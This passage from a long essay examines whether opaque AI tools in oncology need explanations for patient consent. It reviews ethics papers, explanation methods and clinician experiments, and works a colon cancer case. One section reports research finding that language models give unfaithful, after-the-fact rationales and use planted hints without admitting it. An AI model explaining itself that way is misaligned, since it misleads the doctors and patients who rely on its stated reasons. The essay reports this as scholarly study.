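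Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma offer a theory of knowledge for this position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. "Computational reliabilism" applies this idea to software. In earlier work, Durán and Nico Formanek listed four sources of evidence that a computer process is reliable: formal checks and validation, tests of whether small changes upset the results, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

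In *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) summarise the argument that doctors have a moral responsibility to be justified in what they do, and that using a sufficiently reliable system can satisfy it. But Durán and Jongsma think doctors still have to deliberate about what to do, even when the system's result is reliable.

Forecasts can be checked against events. If about three-quarters of the patients with a 75% forecast are alive and disease-free three years later, the forecasts are reliable in a straightforward sense. It is much less clear what would make a ranking correct, because that depends partly on the patient's values. Reliabilism therefore gives the woman a possible reason to believe the forecasting version of the tool, but much less reason to believe the bare version.

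### Are doctors any easier to explain?

Critics of explainability requirements also accuse their opponents of a double standard. Freyer and colleagues trace this objection to London's examples of unexplained treatments, but it also applies to doctors' judgement. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, note that experienced doctors often reach conclusions they can't put into words. They compare this with Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, which comes from experience and can't be learned from a list of rules. One of their examples is a nurse who has a gut feeling that a breathless patient is going into cardiac arrest, not just having an asthma attack. If patients can reasonably rely on a good clinician's hunch, it seems unfair to reject accurate software because its recommendations come without reasons.

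Freyer and colleagues collect several replies. Some writers think the evidence for a model's performance is more likely to be confounded, meaning that some unnoticed factor may be producing the good results. Others think doctors can usually give some useful information about how they reached a decision. This second reply seems better from the patient's point of view. If an oncologist has a hunch, the woman can ask whether it came from something on the scan or from her looking frail. The oncologist may answer poorly or invent a reason on the spot, but may also mention a fact that both of them can check.

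The objection also doesn't show which standard is right. If an unexplained hunch is a weak basis for six months of chemotherapy, perhaps oncologists should have to give better reasons too. Tumour boards already put some pressure on them, because a specialist who wants an unusual plan has to persuade colleagues.

### Telling the patient about the tool's record

Sam Director, a philosopher at the University of Richmond, accepts that patients lose something when an AI's reasoning is opaque, but thinks they can still consent to its recommendation. The University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025) summarises the argument of his *Does Black Box AI in Medicine Compromise Informed Consent?* Director distinguishes two kinds of consent. In first-order consent, the patient can learn how her doctor reasoned from her case to the diagnosis and recommendation. In higher-order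 consent, she doesn't know how the AI reached its result but knows how reliable it is. He concludes that higher-order consent is morally valuable in its own right.

For the woman with colon cancer, higher-order information might be that the hospital had checked the tool's past forecasts against its own patients' outcomes and found them usually close. She couldn't reconstruct the forecast from this, but she would have a reason to take it seriously. She trusts the IDEA figures on much the same basis.

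*Can AI Respect Patient Autonomy?* (2023) defends a similar proposal, an "AI adapted" form of consent in which patients learn what part the AI played in assessing them and in the decision. The essay draws on republican political philosophy, which holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. It accepts opaque tools only for some applications and under certain conditions. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can help provide the kind of explainability that autonomy requires. Theunissen and Browning, whose paper is in Freyer and colleagues' review, go further and base consent mainly on trust in medicine as an institution. That is inadequate for a preference-sensitive decision, because the woman could trust the hospital completely and still not know what six months of oxaliplatin might do to her hands.

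Director's proposal is more careful, but it has a limit that better testing wouldn't remove. A track record supports all of the tool's similar forecasts equally, so the woman can't use it to find out whether hers is one of the mistakes. She could sometimes find out from first-order reasons. If the forecast depended on her having six affected lymph nodes, she or her oncologist could point out that she had two.

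### Approving tools according to risk

In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) consider the hospital's decision to adopt a tool rather than the patient's decision about treatment. They think the hospital's decision should depend on the tool's risks, not on whether anyone can interpret its workings. They argue that explaining how a system operates doesn't necessarily justify using it, and like London, they point to drugs that nobody can fully explain.

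Their procedure starts with whether there is a sound scientific case for the tool. The hospital then looks for things that could go wrong in practice, such as biased data or equipment that doesn't match, and weighs the likely harms against the benefits. The result places the tool in one of three categories:

| Category | What the hospital should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk (standard use) | Introduce it directly, with monitoring and little human oversight | Writing discharge summaries, analysing diagnostic images |
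| Moderate risk (innovative use) | Get approval from a research ethics committee, keep humans overseeing the output, and compare the tool with current practice | Judging urgency in emergency departments, allocating livers for transplant |
| High risk (experimental use) | Get the same approval and oversight, and begin with early studies of safety and usefulness | Selecting embryos for IVF |

If allocating livers is a moderate risk, a tool that ranks chemotherapy courses would probably need at least an ethics committee's approval and a comparison with ordinary care.

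The arithmetic behind the categories is less convincing. Allen and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and the uncertainty of the estimates, so a poorly understood harm counts for more. But they calculate expected benefit the same way, and they define uncertainty as one divided by confidence. If a hospital applied this formula literally, halving its confidence in a benefit would double the benefit's calculated size. Allen and colleagues attach no numbers to the categories, so hospitals would presumably use the formula as a checklist.

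Consent comes last. If patients will interact with the tool directly, the hospital should offer it to them, tell them how confident clinicians are in it and let them refuse. If patients won't interact with it directly, the hospital can introduce it without asking them, though Allen and colleagues have administrative software in mind here. The oncologist's tool fits neither case well, because the woman never uses it but it may change what her doctor tells her about her treatment.

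### An explanation for the doctor

Lim and colleagues think the debate has concentrated too much on what doctors owe to patients. They argue that transparency also matters because it lets practitioners engage critically with a tool, as they might with a colleague, by examining its reasons, comparing them with their own and deciding whether to change their minds. They call a tool transparent if a practitioner can realistically get to know its relevant workings, given their training and resources. The model may be simple enough to understand directly, or a second model may track it closely. They count transparency as a reason in a tool's favour, but they don't claim that doctors should always choose the transparent tool, because an opaque one might be more accurate.

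Savulescu co-wrote both this paper and Allen and colleagues' risk procedure, and the two positions are compatible. A hospital may be entitled to use a tool nobody can interpret and still have good reason to prefer one its doctors can interpret.

Two of Lim and colleagues' examples are close to the running case. In one, a doctor plans treatment X and a transparent tool recommends Y. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it and finds a link to a genetic risk she had overlooked, so she changes her plan and knows why. In the other example, the tool is opaque. If it has proved more accurate than doctors, she can expect a worse result from X. If she switches to Y, she must set aside her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as harmful to her integrity. She might also be tempted to make up a rationale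 for Y, which could mislead both her and her patient.

The patient can benefit from the transparent tool even if she never hears how it works. Suppose the woman's oncologist could see that her low forecast depended mainly on a blood test after surgery, which showed a raised level of CEA, a protein that some bowel cancers release. The oncologist could repeat the test. If the level was still high, the oncologist could investigate further and tell her, in ordinary medical terms, why her risk might be greater than her stage suggested. If someone had entered the result wrongly, the oncologist could correct it and run the tool again, and the disagreement might disappear before her appointment.

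An explanation owed to the doctor can reach the patient indirectly, as better advice. This fits the survey by Hantel and colleagues, in which oncologists expected themselves to be able to explain the AI far more often than they expected patients to. But the benefit depends on what the doctor does with the explanation, and an oncologist who is running late may not read it. Lim and colleagues want explanations in plain language and basic AI training for the clinicians who use these tools. Even then, the patient would have to trust her doctor to notice when the AI's reasoning is bad and to share it with her when it is good.

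### Where the papers divide

Freyer and colleagues reviewed 44 ethics papers published between 2016 and 2024. Seventeen argued that medical AI must by default either be understandable by design or come with an explanation method, and 27 rejected that requirement. Ten of the 27 argued that the need for an explanation depends on the circumstances, such as how much is at stake. Blackman and Veerapen analysed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

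These totals are a poor guide to what the writers think. Freyer and colleagues count Chan among the 27 because Chan allows opaque tools in some cases, such as for patients in desperate situations with little to lose. But Chan's main point is that doctors should otherwise avoid relying on them. A few writers also contributed to several of the 27 papers, so the papers don't represent 27 independent opinions.

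In the arguments the reviews collect, supporters of requiring an explanation say that patients must understand an AI recommendation to share in the decision. Opponents say it is enough to tell patients about the risks and benefits, how the hospital uses the tool, and where the tool may be biased. Some add that most patients couldn't follow a full causal explanation. Much of this dispute can be resolved by specifying what the patient is supposed to weigh. The opponents are right that she can choose between two courses of chemotherapy without a full causal explanation, but the tool's advice can't contribute much to the discussion if, as the supporters fear, nobody in the room can say anything about it.

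Not everyone is moving towards the more permissive view. In 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reported no ethical consensus even on whether consent requires telling patients that an opaque algorithm was involved. A 2025 article, *Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*, still treats explainability as essential to any medical procedure, arguing that every procedure involves consent.

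### When the tool and the doctor disagree

Suppose the tool had ranked three months first, as the oncologist did. The oncologist could explain the plan exactly as before. The unexplained agreement might make the oncologist and the patient a little too confident, but the patient's consent would have been just as good without the tool.

When the tool ranks six months of chemotherapy first, the oncologist's reasons count against its recommendation. The trial results for FOLFOX give the oncologist grounds for offering six months, with or without the tool. But nobody can support the additional claim that six months is better for this particular patient.

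Chan's account doesn't quite cover this situation. Chan permits "co-pilot" use, in which the doctor independently confirms the tool's suggestion, much as a writer accepts a spellchecker's correction after seeing the mistake. Chan assumes the doctor will be able to do this if trials support the treatment for the patient's illness. Here the oncologist has read the trials and can confirm that six months is a defensible choice, but not that it is the better one.

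When the doctor and the tool disagree, Chan suggests that the doctor ask a colleague, and thinks a doctor who still isn't persuaded may follow their own judgement. But Chan also calls it reasonable to tell the patient about the disagreement, answer her questions, explain that the tool is opaque and let her decide. Letting her decide makes sense only if she can choose well without the tool's rationale, which Chan doubted earlier in the paper.

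Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, argue that doctors have no right to ignore a tool that demonstrably helps them make better decisions for their patients. But doctors may depart from its advice, and sometimes must, if they have reasons to think it isn't best for the individual patient. The woman's oncologist has such reasons. This is also a good answer to Bjerring and Busch, because even if doctors had a prima facie obligation to follow a more accurate tool, a fact about the patient that the tool had left out could outweigh that obligation.

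The replies in defence of opaque tools don't all fare equally well here:

- **The double-standard objection** has little force. It compares unexplained software with unexplained intuition, and this oncologist isn't relying on intuition. It would apply again if the plan for three months were only a hunch.
- **London's argument** still works, but it needs a different kind of evidence. Aspirin only had to be better than going without it. The tool has to be better than a competent oncologist with reasons, in the cases where they disagree. Good average accuracy doesn't show that.
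- **Computational reliabilism** has the same difficulty. The oncologist's judgement may also be a reliable process, and knowing that both are usually right doesn't tell the woman which to believe this time.
- **Director's higher-order consent** survives as an account of what she could learn about the tool, but it leaves her with an awkward comparison. She can ask how each of the oncologist's reasons bears on her life. All she can do with a track record is decide how far to trust it.
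- **Allen and colleagues' procedure** can tell the hospital whether to adopt the tool, but it was never meant to settle a disagreement over one patient.

Lim and colleagues' argument is stronger when the doctor and the tool disagree. A doctor who agrees with a tool can manage without its reasons, but a disagreement may mean that one of them has missed something, and the doctor needs the reasons to find out what. Lim and colleagues quote Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who write that with an unexplainable system, "a disagreement is not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". This is still true if the patient makes the decision, and she knows less than her oncologist about why the recommendations differ.

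She can still give valid consent to six months if she understands the figures and has her own reasons for wanting the longer course. Her consent is weaker if she chooses it only because the tool ranked it first. If she has only the bare version and no track record, all she can weigh is that the tool's recommendation differs from her doctor's.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" of collaboration, in which a clinician and an algorithm perform the same task and someone then has to weigh their answers against each other.

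One method the paper suggests is to average the probabilities that the doctor and the algorithm assign to each possible diagnosis. Treatment plans are harder to average. The midpoint between three months and six is four and a half months, which the IDEA trials didn't test. The other method is to treat the algorithm as a second medical opinion, but a second opinion from a doctor normally comes with reasons. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose that another clinician help resolve a disagreement with an unexplainable system. If a second oncologist finds a good reason for six months, the woman can weigh it like any other. If not, her own oncologist can tell her that neither of them could find one.

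## Can today's explanation methods supply the missing reasons?

Before consulting a second oncologist, the woman's oncologist could try to get reasons from the software. Depending on which method is used to explain what the opaque tool does with a patient's data, the oncologist might get a list of the inputs that mattered most, a coloured image, a note of what would have changed the ranking, or a confidently worded paragraph of medical prose. The woman wants to know why six months would be better for her, which most of these methods don't explain.

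### Models simple enough to read

The surest way to explain a model is to build one that people can follow. Such a model might add a fixed number of points for each feature of the patient, or work through a tree of questions, such as whether the cancer has reached more than three lymph nodes. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, call these models interpretable. The explanation of an interpretable model is exact because it is the calculation itself. The breast cancer calculator PREDICT is an interpretable model.

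Babic and colleagues think that insisting on readable models could reduce accuracy with images and genetic sequences, which involve enormous numbers of inputs. They expect little loss when the data are well structured and the features have medical meaning. Age, stage and blood tests are data of this kind. If the woman's hospital has bought an opaque tool that uses only these, somebody should ask the manufacturer what benefit there is in its being opaque.

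For an opaque tool, the oncologist has to settle for a post-hoc explanation, produced after the fact by a separate method or by asking the model itself. Babic and colleagues describe the usual method, in which a second, simpler model learns to imitate the opaque model from its predictions, without data on the patients' outcomes. The simpler model may imitate those predictions well only for cases close to the one in question, and the opaque model still makes the recommendations. The imitation can't be perfect, since a simple model that always matched the opaque one would make the opaque one unnecessary.

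### A Shapley attribution worked by hand

Feature attribution divides a prediction among its inputs. One popular method, SHAP, uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among players who contributed different amounts. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the patient's prediction and a baseline, usually the average prediction.

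Suppose a model much simpler than the hospital's predicts the risk of recurrence from age and node status alone. The figures are invented and don't describe the woman's own case.

| Information used | Predicted risk of recurrence |
|---|---|
| Neither (baseline) | 20% |
| Age only | 26% |
| Node status only | 30% |
| Age and node status | 40% |

The full prediction is 20 points above the baseline. How much of that belongs to age depends on the order in which the inputs arrive. If age comes first, it adds 6 points (from 20 to 26) and node status adds the other 14. If node status comes first, it adds 10 points and age adds the other 10. Shapley's rule takes the average over the two orders:

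- Age: (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points
- Node status: (14 + 10) / 2 = 12 points

The two shares add up to 20, as they should. On their own, though, age and node status add only 6 and 10 points. The other 4 points appear only when the model has both, and the rule gives half of them to each. This equal split is a convention about fair division and isn't based on evidence about the patient's tumour. Ten inputs can be added in more than 3.6 million different orders, so software usually estimates the averages or uses a mathematical shortcut.

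An oncologist who sees "age 8, nodes 12" knows how far each factor moved this prediction from the baseline. That can help her notice that someone entered the wrong number of nodes, but it doesn't show what causes recurrence. Age might matter in the model only because older patients in its training data more often stopped chemotherapy early, and another model with equally good predictions might give those 8 points to frailty instead. *To explain or not to explain?*, a 2022 article, warns that clinicians may mistake the correlations behind such explanations for causes, and that some of those correlations may be due to chance.

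The attribution is even less help with the length of treatment. A patient with a 40% risk of recurrence might benefit a lot from three extra months, a little or not at all. Software could apply the same arithmetic to the difference between two forecasts, such as the five points between 70% and 75% in the woman's case, and might attribute most of the gain to one blood test. This would be closer to what she wants to know, but it would still explain only the tool's estimate. Researchers would have to compare the two courses in patients with that blood result to find out whether they do benefit more from six months.

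### Heat maps and counterfactuals

Developers often use heat maps to explain the output of tools that read images. These maps colour the regions that most influenced the output. A heat map of a biopsy slide might show a doctor that one corner of the tissue mattered, but not whether this was because of the shape of the glands, the density of the cells or a smear of stain.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that when an explanation highlights a region of an image, people have to decide for themselves what the region means. They tend to assume that the model used the same features they would have used. Ghassemi and colleagues think explanations can help developers examine how a model behaves overall, but they doubt that current methods can justify a decision about one patient. They would focus instead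 on testing models thoroughly in varied populations.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. The woman's oncologist might learn that the tool would have ranked three months first if her CEA, the protein measured in her blood after surgery, had been normal. This is probably the easiest of these explanations to pass on to a patient. The oncologist can also check it directly, without an imitation model, by changing the CEA value and running the tool again.

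However, many counterfactuals are usually true at once. The ranking might also have changed if she were 61, or if one node had been affected instead of two, and the designers' choices determine which of these the oncologist sees. All of them describe how the tool behaves. Typing a lower CEA into the form would change the ranking without changing her cancer. A counterfactual can at least show how stable the ranking is. If entering her age as a year younger would reverse it, her oncologist has little reason to give up a considered plan.

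### "Ersatz understanding"

Babic and colleagues' main objection is that post-hoc explanations may not give the actual reasons for a prediction. Users can then think they understand the opaque model better than they do, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". The explanations can also be unstable, so that changing a few pixels in an image produces a quite different explanation even though the prediction barely changes. After a mistake, an investigator who relies on such an explanation may be misled about what went wrong in the model.

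They want regulators to assess instead how well a device performs when its intended users operate it, with clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see the new outputs, so that users can find their own counterfactuals. They make an exception for rationing scarce treatment, such as dialysis machines, where they would prefer a readable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness may require everyone to know the rules in advance.

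These objections date from 2021, but the technical ones remain. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still lists instability, inconsistent methods and poor fidelity to the underlying model among the problems.

Lim and colleagues allow that a close imitation may be good enough, but someone would have to check how well it matches the tool for the kind of patient in question. An imitation that matches the tool for 95 patients in 100 could fail for the other five, and a patient whose forecast has surprised her oncologist may well be one of them.

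A better reply is that post-hoc explanations can give doctors something useful to check even when they aren't reliable reasons. If an attribution highlights the woman's CEA, repeating the test is worthwhile whether or not the attribution described the tool correctly. This helps only if doctors follow up on what they see, and several experiments have looked at whether they do.

### Do explanations help doctors catch mistakes?

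Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused it. They saw some predictions from a standard AI model and some from a model with a systematic bias. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

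Without AI, their diagnoses were accurate 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps therefore recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a full recovery.

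Yet the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heat maps showed evidence of bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this evidence, a clinician had to work out what the coloured patch meant, see that it had no bearing on the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction.

Heat maps also added little in a smaller study of specialists. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with AI predictions, and finally with predictions and heat maps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but the second increase wasn't statistically significant.

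Those were diagnoses, which are right or wrong. Treatment decisions are closer to the running case. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI suggestion shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with doctors who had no suggestion, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with a list of the most important features. Some doctors remarked that the listed features made no physiological sense. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the explained advice.

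The study measured influence, but it couldn't show whether anyone prescribed better because there was no agreed correct dose. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) set a standard for comparison by having five experts rate every available treatment for six difficult sepsis cases. They then asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments. Each physician was randomly assigned one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each also decided one case without AI.

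| Advice from the AI | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three formats was significantly better than no AI. The single recommendation did better than the list of options to avoid, which surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to protect the physicians' own reasoning. The recommendations were often poor. Physicians who saw a poor one tended to choose a similar plan, for instance by accepting the suggested fluids but changing the drugs, and these adjusted plans were often much better. But physicians shown a recommendation also chose that exact plan more often than unaided physicians did, with no clear sign that they did so less when it was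 poor.

None of these formats explained the AI's reasoning, so the experiment compared different amounts of advice and did not directly test the effect of giving reasons. It does suggest a use for the version of the woman's tool that shows only a recommendation. Seven participants wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. An oncologist who sees "six months" might likewise review the pathology report. The woman has no pathology training and no chart to review, so she can do much less with the same recommendation.

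Some kinds of information seem to prompt doctors to recheck the chart more reliably than others. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) listened to 25 physicians think aloud while using several AI displays on sepsis cases. One display listed features that made a patient unusual among similar patients. For one woman, it flagged a history of heart valve disease that her latest scan didn't show. Four of the five physicians who saw this looked for other signs of heart trouble and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. The display also listed features typical of similar patients, but the researchers saw no sign that these influenced anybody.

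Five physicians are too few to prove much, but the result fits the idea that explanations can serve as leads. If the woman's oncologist read that her CEA was high for someone at her stage, the oncologist could investigate why, but would learn nothing new from a list with "stage III" at the top.

### A language model's written reasons

If the hospital's tool were a language model, the oncologist could ask why it recommended six months. The reply might mention the affected nodes, the patient's good general health and the chance of clearing any remaining cancer cells. It would sound like a colleague's explanation, but the model might have generated it to fit an answer it had reached in some other way.

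Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews the evidence that many explanations are not faithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with irrelevant features of the prompt, which the models' explanations never mentioned. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found after-the-fact rationalisation even when prompts were realistic and contained no planted bias. Its frequency varied widely between commercial models.

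Medical studies have since used similar tests. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) examined leading commercial models in three ways:

- **Removing stated reasons.** The researchers took out elements that the explanation had mentioned and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the stated reason may have been decoration.
- **Reordering the options.** They changed the arrangement of the answer choices, which has no medical meaning, and looked at whether the explanations acknowledged its effect.
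- **Planting hints.** They supplied correct and misleading hints and checked whether a model that used one admitted it.

The study reports systematic unfaithfulness, with weaknesses that differed between models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested several models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and found that the reasoning behind correct answers was often less faithful than the reasoning behind incorrect ones. Matching answers could also hide different or invented reasoning, so asking the model twice and getting "six months" both times wouldn't show that its stated reasoning was faithful.

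The removal tests need some caution because a model may have two sufficient grounds for an answer. Removing either one then changes nothing, so the test may count both as unused. This may partly explain why correct answers scored badly, since easy questions often have several clues that point to the same answer. The hint and ordering tests avoid this problem. But exam questions have a correct answer, and the rates may not be the same for a decision about chemotherapy that depends on the patient's preferences.

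Written reasoning can still help doctors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw either a GPT-4 diagnosis with little or no explanation, a GPT-4 list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a GPT-4 diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

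Part of the advantage may have come from better diagnoses, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was no longer statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, but this also removed cases where the help might have mattered most.

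Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to recognise errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, but hardly when it is compared with the plain diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain diagnosis and 80.0% with the list. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted the diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong. They seem to have judged the diagnosis and paid less attention to whether the reasoning was correct.

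A patient is less able to notice a bad argument. A person who can talk easily about nodes and relapse has usually studied them, but a language model can argue equally fluently for three months of treatment or for six. A rationale that would suit almost any patient with stage III cancer may make the woman more confident in the recommendation even though it contains nothing specific to her case.

An unfaithful rationale can still contain a good reason. If it includes the finding that FOLFOX patients in the IDEA trials did slightly better with six months of treatment, the oncologist can look up the result, which supports six months with or without the model. But faithfulness matters if she wants to know whether the recommendation itself deserves weight, because a true statement that played no part in producing the recommendation can't show that it was well founded.

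Some designs tie the explanation more closely to the output. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) compares asking a model to justify itself with rationale extraction, in which one component selects parts of the input and another makes the prediction from those parts. The oncologist would then know which sentences of the woman's record the prediction came from, but might understand no better than before how the model got from those sentences to six months.

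### What patients get from explanations

Nearly all of these experiments tested professionals. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a 2026 study of health apps, notes that common explanation methods were designed mainly for developers and data scientists, and that researchers haven't yet systematically evaluated how well explanations work for people without technical training. Good evidence about patients choosing a treatment seems even scarcer.

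The imaging review includes one relevant experiment, with 118 participants who weren't medical experts. Researchers randomly assigned them to counterfactual explanations or to one of two methods that mark the influential parts of an image. The counterfactual group did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Everyone received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having an explanation is better than having none. Understanding how an AI classifies images is also very different from understanding what six months of oxaliplatin might do.

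Trust is a poor substitute measure, because patients often overrate what they have understood about their treatment, and even the intensive care doctors' opinions of the explanations didn't match their behaviour. An explanation that made patients trust right and wrong recommendations equally would leave them worse off. A more useful study would give patients the same forecasts with and without explanations, then ask them to state the chances of relapse and nerve damage. Some forecasts should be based on a deliberate mistake that a patient could catch. For example, if the woman were told that the ranking depended mainly on a raised CEA, she might remember reading in the letter about her last blood test that it was normal.

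## How likely is the tool to be right when it disagrees with the doctor?

Suppose the hospital knows that its tool picks the better treatment for 85% of patients, and that its oncologists do so for 80%. The woman with colon cancer can't take 85% as the chance that six months of chemotherapy is better for her, because that figure includes patients for whom the tool and the oncologist agreed, and in her case they disagree.

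### From overall accuracy to disagreements

In the simplest case, every patient has two options and exactly one is right. Let *t* be the share of patients for whom the tool picks the right option, *d* the share for whom the doctor does, and *q* the share for whom the tool and the doctor disagree.

With only two options, one of them must be right whenever they disagree. The disagreements therefore consist of patients for whom only the tool is right (a share *a* of all patients) and patients for whom only the doctor is right (a share *b*), so *a* + *b* = *q*. Patients for whom both are right count equally towards *t* and *d* and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so *a* − *b* = *t* − *d*. Adding the two equations gives 2*a* = *q* + (*t* − *d*). Dividing by 2*q* gives the share of disagreements in which the tool is right:

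*a*/*q* = 1/2 + (*t* − *d*)/(2*q*)

If the tool and the doctor are equally accurate, the tool has a one-half chance of being right when they disagree, even if both are right 99% of the time. Otherwise, its chance depends on how often they disagree, which depends on how often they make the same errors.

If the tool's and the doctor's errors are independent, the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the tool is wrong. If the tool is right for 85% of patients and the doctor for 80%, then only the tool is right for 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of patients, and only the doctor for 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%. They disagree on 29% of patients, and the tool is right in about 59% of those cases. But if they have the same accuracies and disagree on only 10% of patients, the tool is right in 75% of the disagreements.

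| Out of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Disagreement on only 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 680 | 775 |
| Only the tool right | 170 | 75 |
| Only the doctor right | 120 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 125 |
| **Tool right when they disagree** | 59% | 75% |
| **Both right when they agree** | 96% | 86% |

With these two accuracies, the tool and the doctor could disagree in anywhere from 5% to 35% of cases. The tool would be right in all of the disagreements at the low end and in 57% of them at the high end. A hospital that knows only the accuracies therefore can't tell its doctors much about disagreements. It would have to count them, and there may be few. If the true rate of disagreement is 10%, a study of 200 patients will contain about 20. Even if the tool is right in 15 of those, the result is compatible with the tool being right in anywhere from about half to nine in ten disagreements.

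### What the averages hide

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, counted disagreements in 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care clinic run with Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. The patients were adults with common complaints such as coughs and urinary infections. An AI system questioned each patient by chat and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A doctor then saw the patient by video and decided what to do.

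The AI and the doctor differed on something in 43.2% of visits. Experienced physicians rated both sets of decisions. They scored the AI higher in 20.8% of all visits and the doctor higher in 11.3%, and rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations and 67.1% of the doctors' decisions as optimal. In about 19% of visits only the AI's advice was optimal, and in about 9% only the doctor's was, so when just one was optimal, it was the AI's about two times in three.

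That ratio varied widely by complaint. For urinary symptoms, the raters preferred the AI in 40.8% of visits and the doctor in 9.2%. For vaginal symptoms, they preferred each in 14.4%, though there were only 32 such visits. A doctor who applied the overall ratio to every patient would trust the AI too little for urinary symptoms and too much for vaginal symptoms.

The doctors also learned things the AI didn't know. Some patients gave a different account on video from the one they had typed, and sometimes the doctor could see that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. The AI was better at following guidelines, ordering appropriate tests and referring patients who needed to be seen in person. If the woman with colon cancer has told her oncologist that her fingertips already tingle, and nobody has written it down, her oncologist has the same advantage over the tool that these doctors had.

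The comparison may overstate how well the AI did. K Health, which developed it, paid for the study and took part in the rating, and the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI. The study also left out 133 visits in which the AI gave no advice because its confidence was low. Nobody followed up the patients to see who recovered. But the doctors could have read the AI's suggestions by scrolling down, so some of their good decisions may have come from the AI.

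At least a quarter of the disagreements ended with equal scores, which the formula doesn't allow for. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, think that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses, and that the doctor and the AI may both be wrong or both partly right. In their invented case, a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung has a history of bleeding from the gut. The tool recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor prefers to wait and watch, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with those drugs. A short course of blood thinners is also possible, and the guidelines don't settle which option is best.

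A preference-sensitive decision may have no right option to count, and any ranking of the options already depends on somebody's view of how much numb fingers matter. We can still apply the formula to narrower factual questions, such as whether the longer course would lower this woman's risk of relapse by more than two points. But we can't check even that in a single patient, because if she has six months of treatment and stays well, nobody will know whether three months would have done the same.

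### The tool as a second opinion

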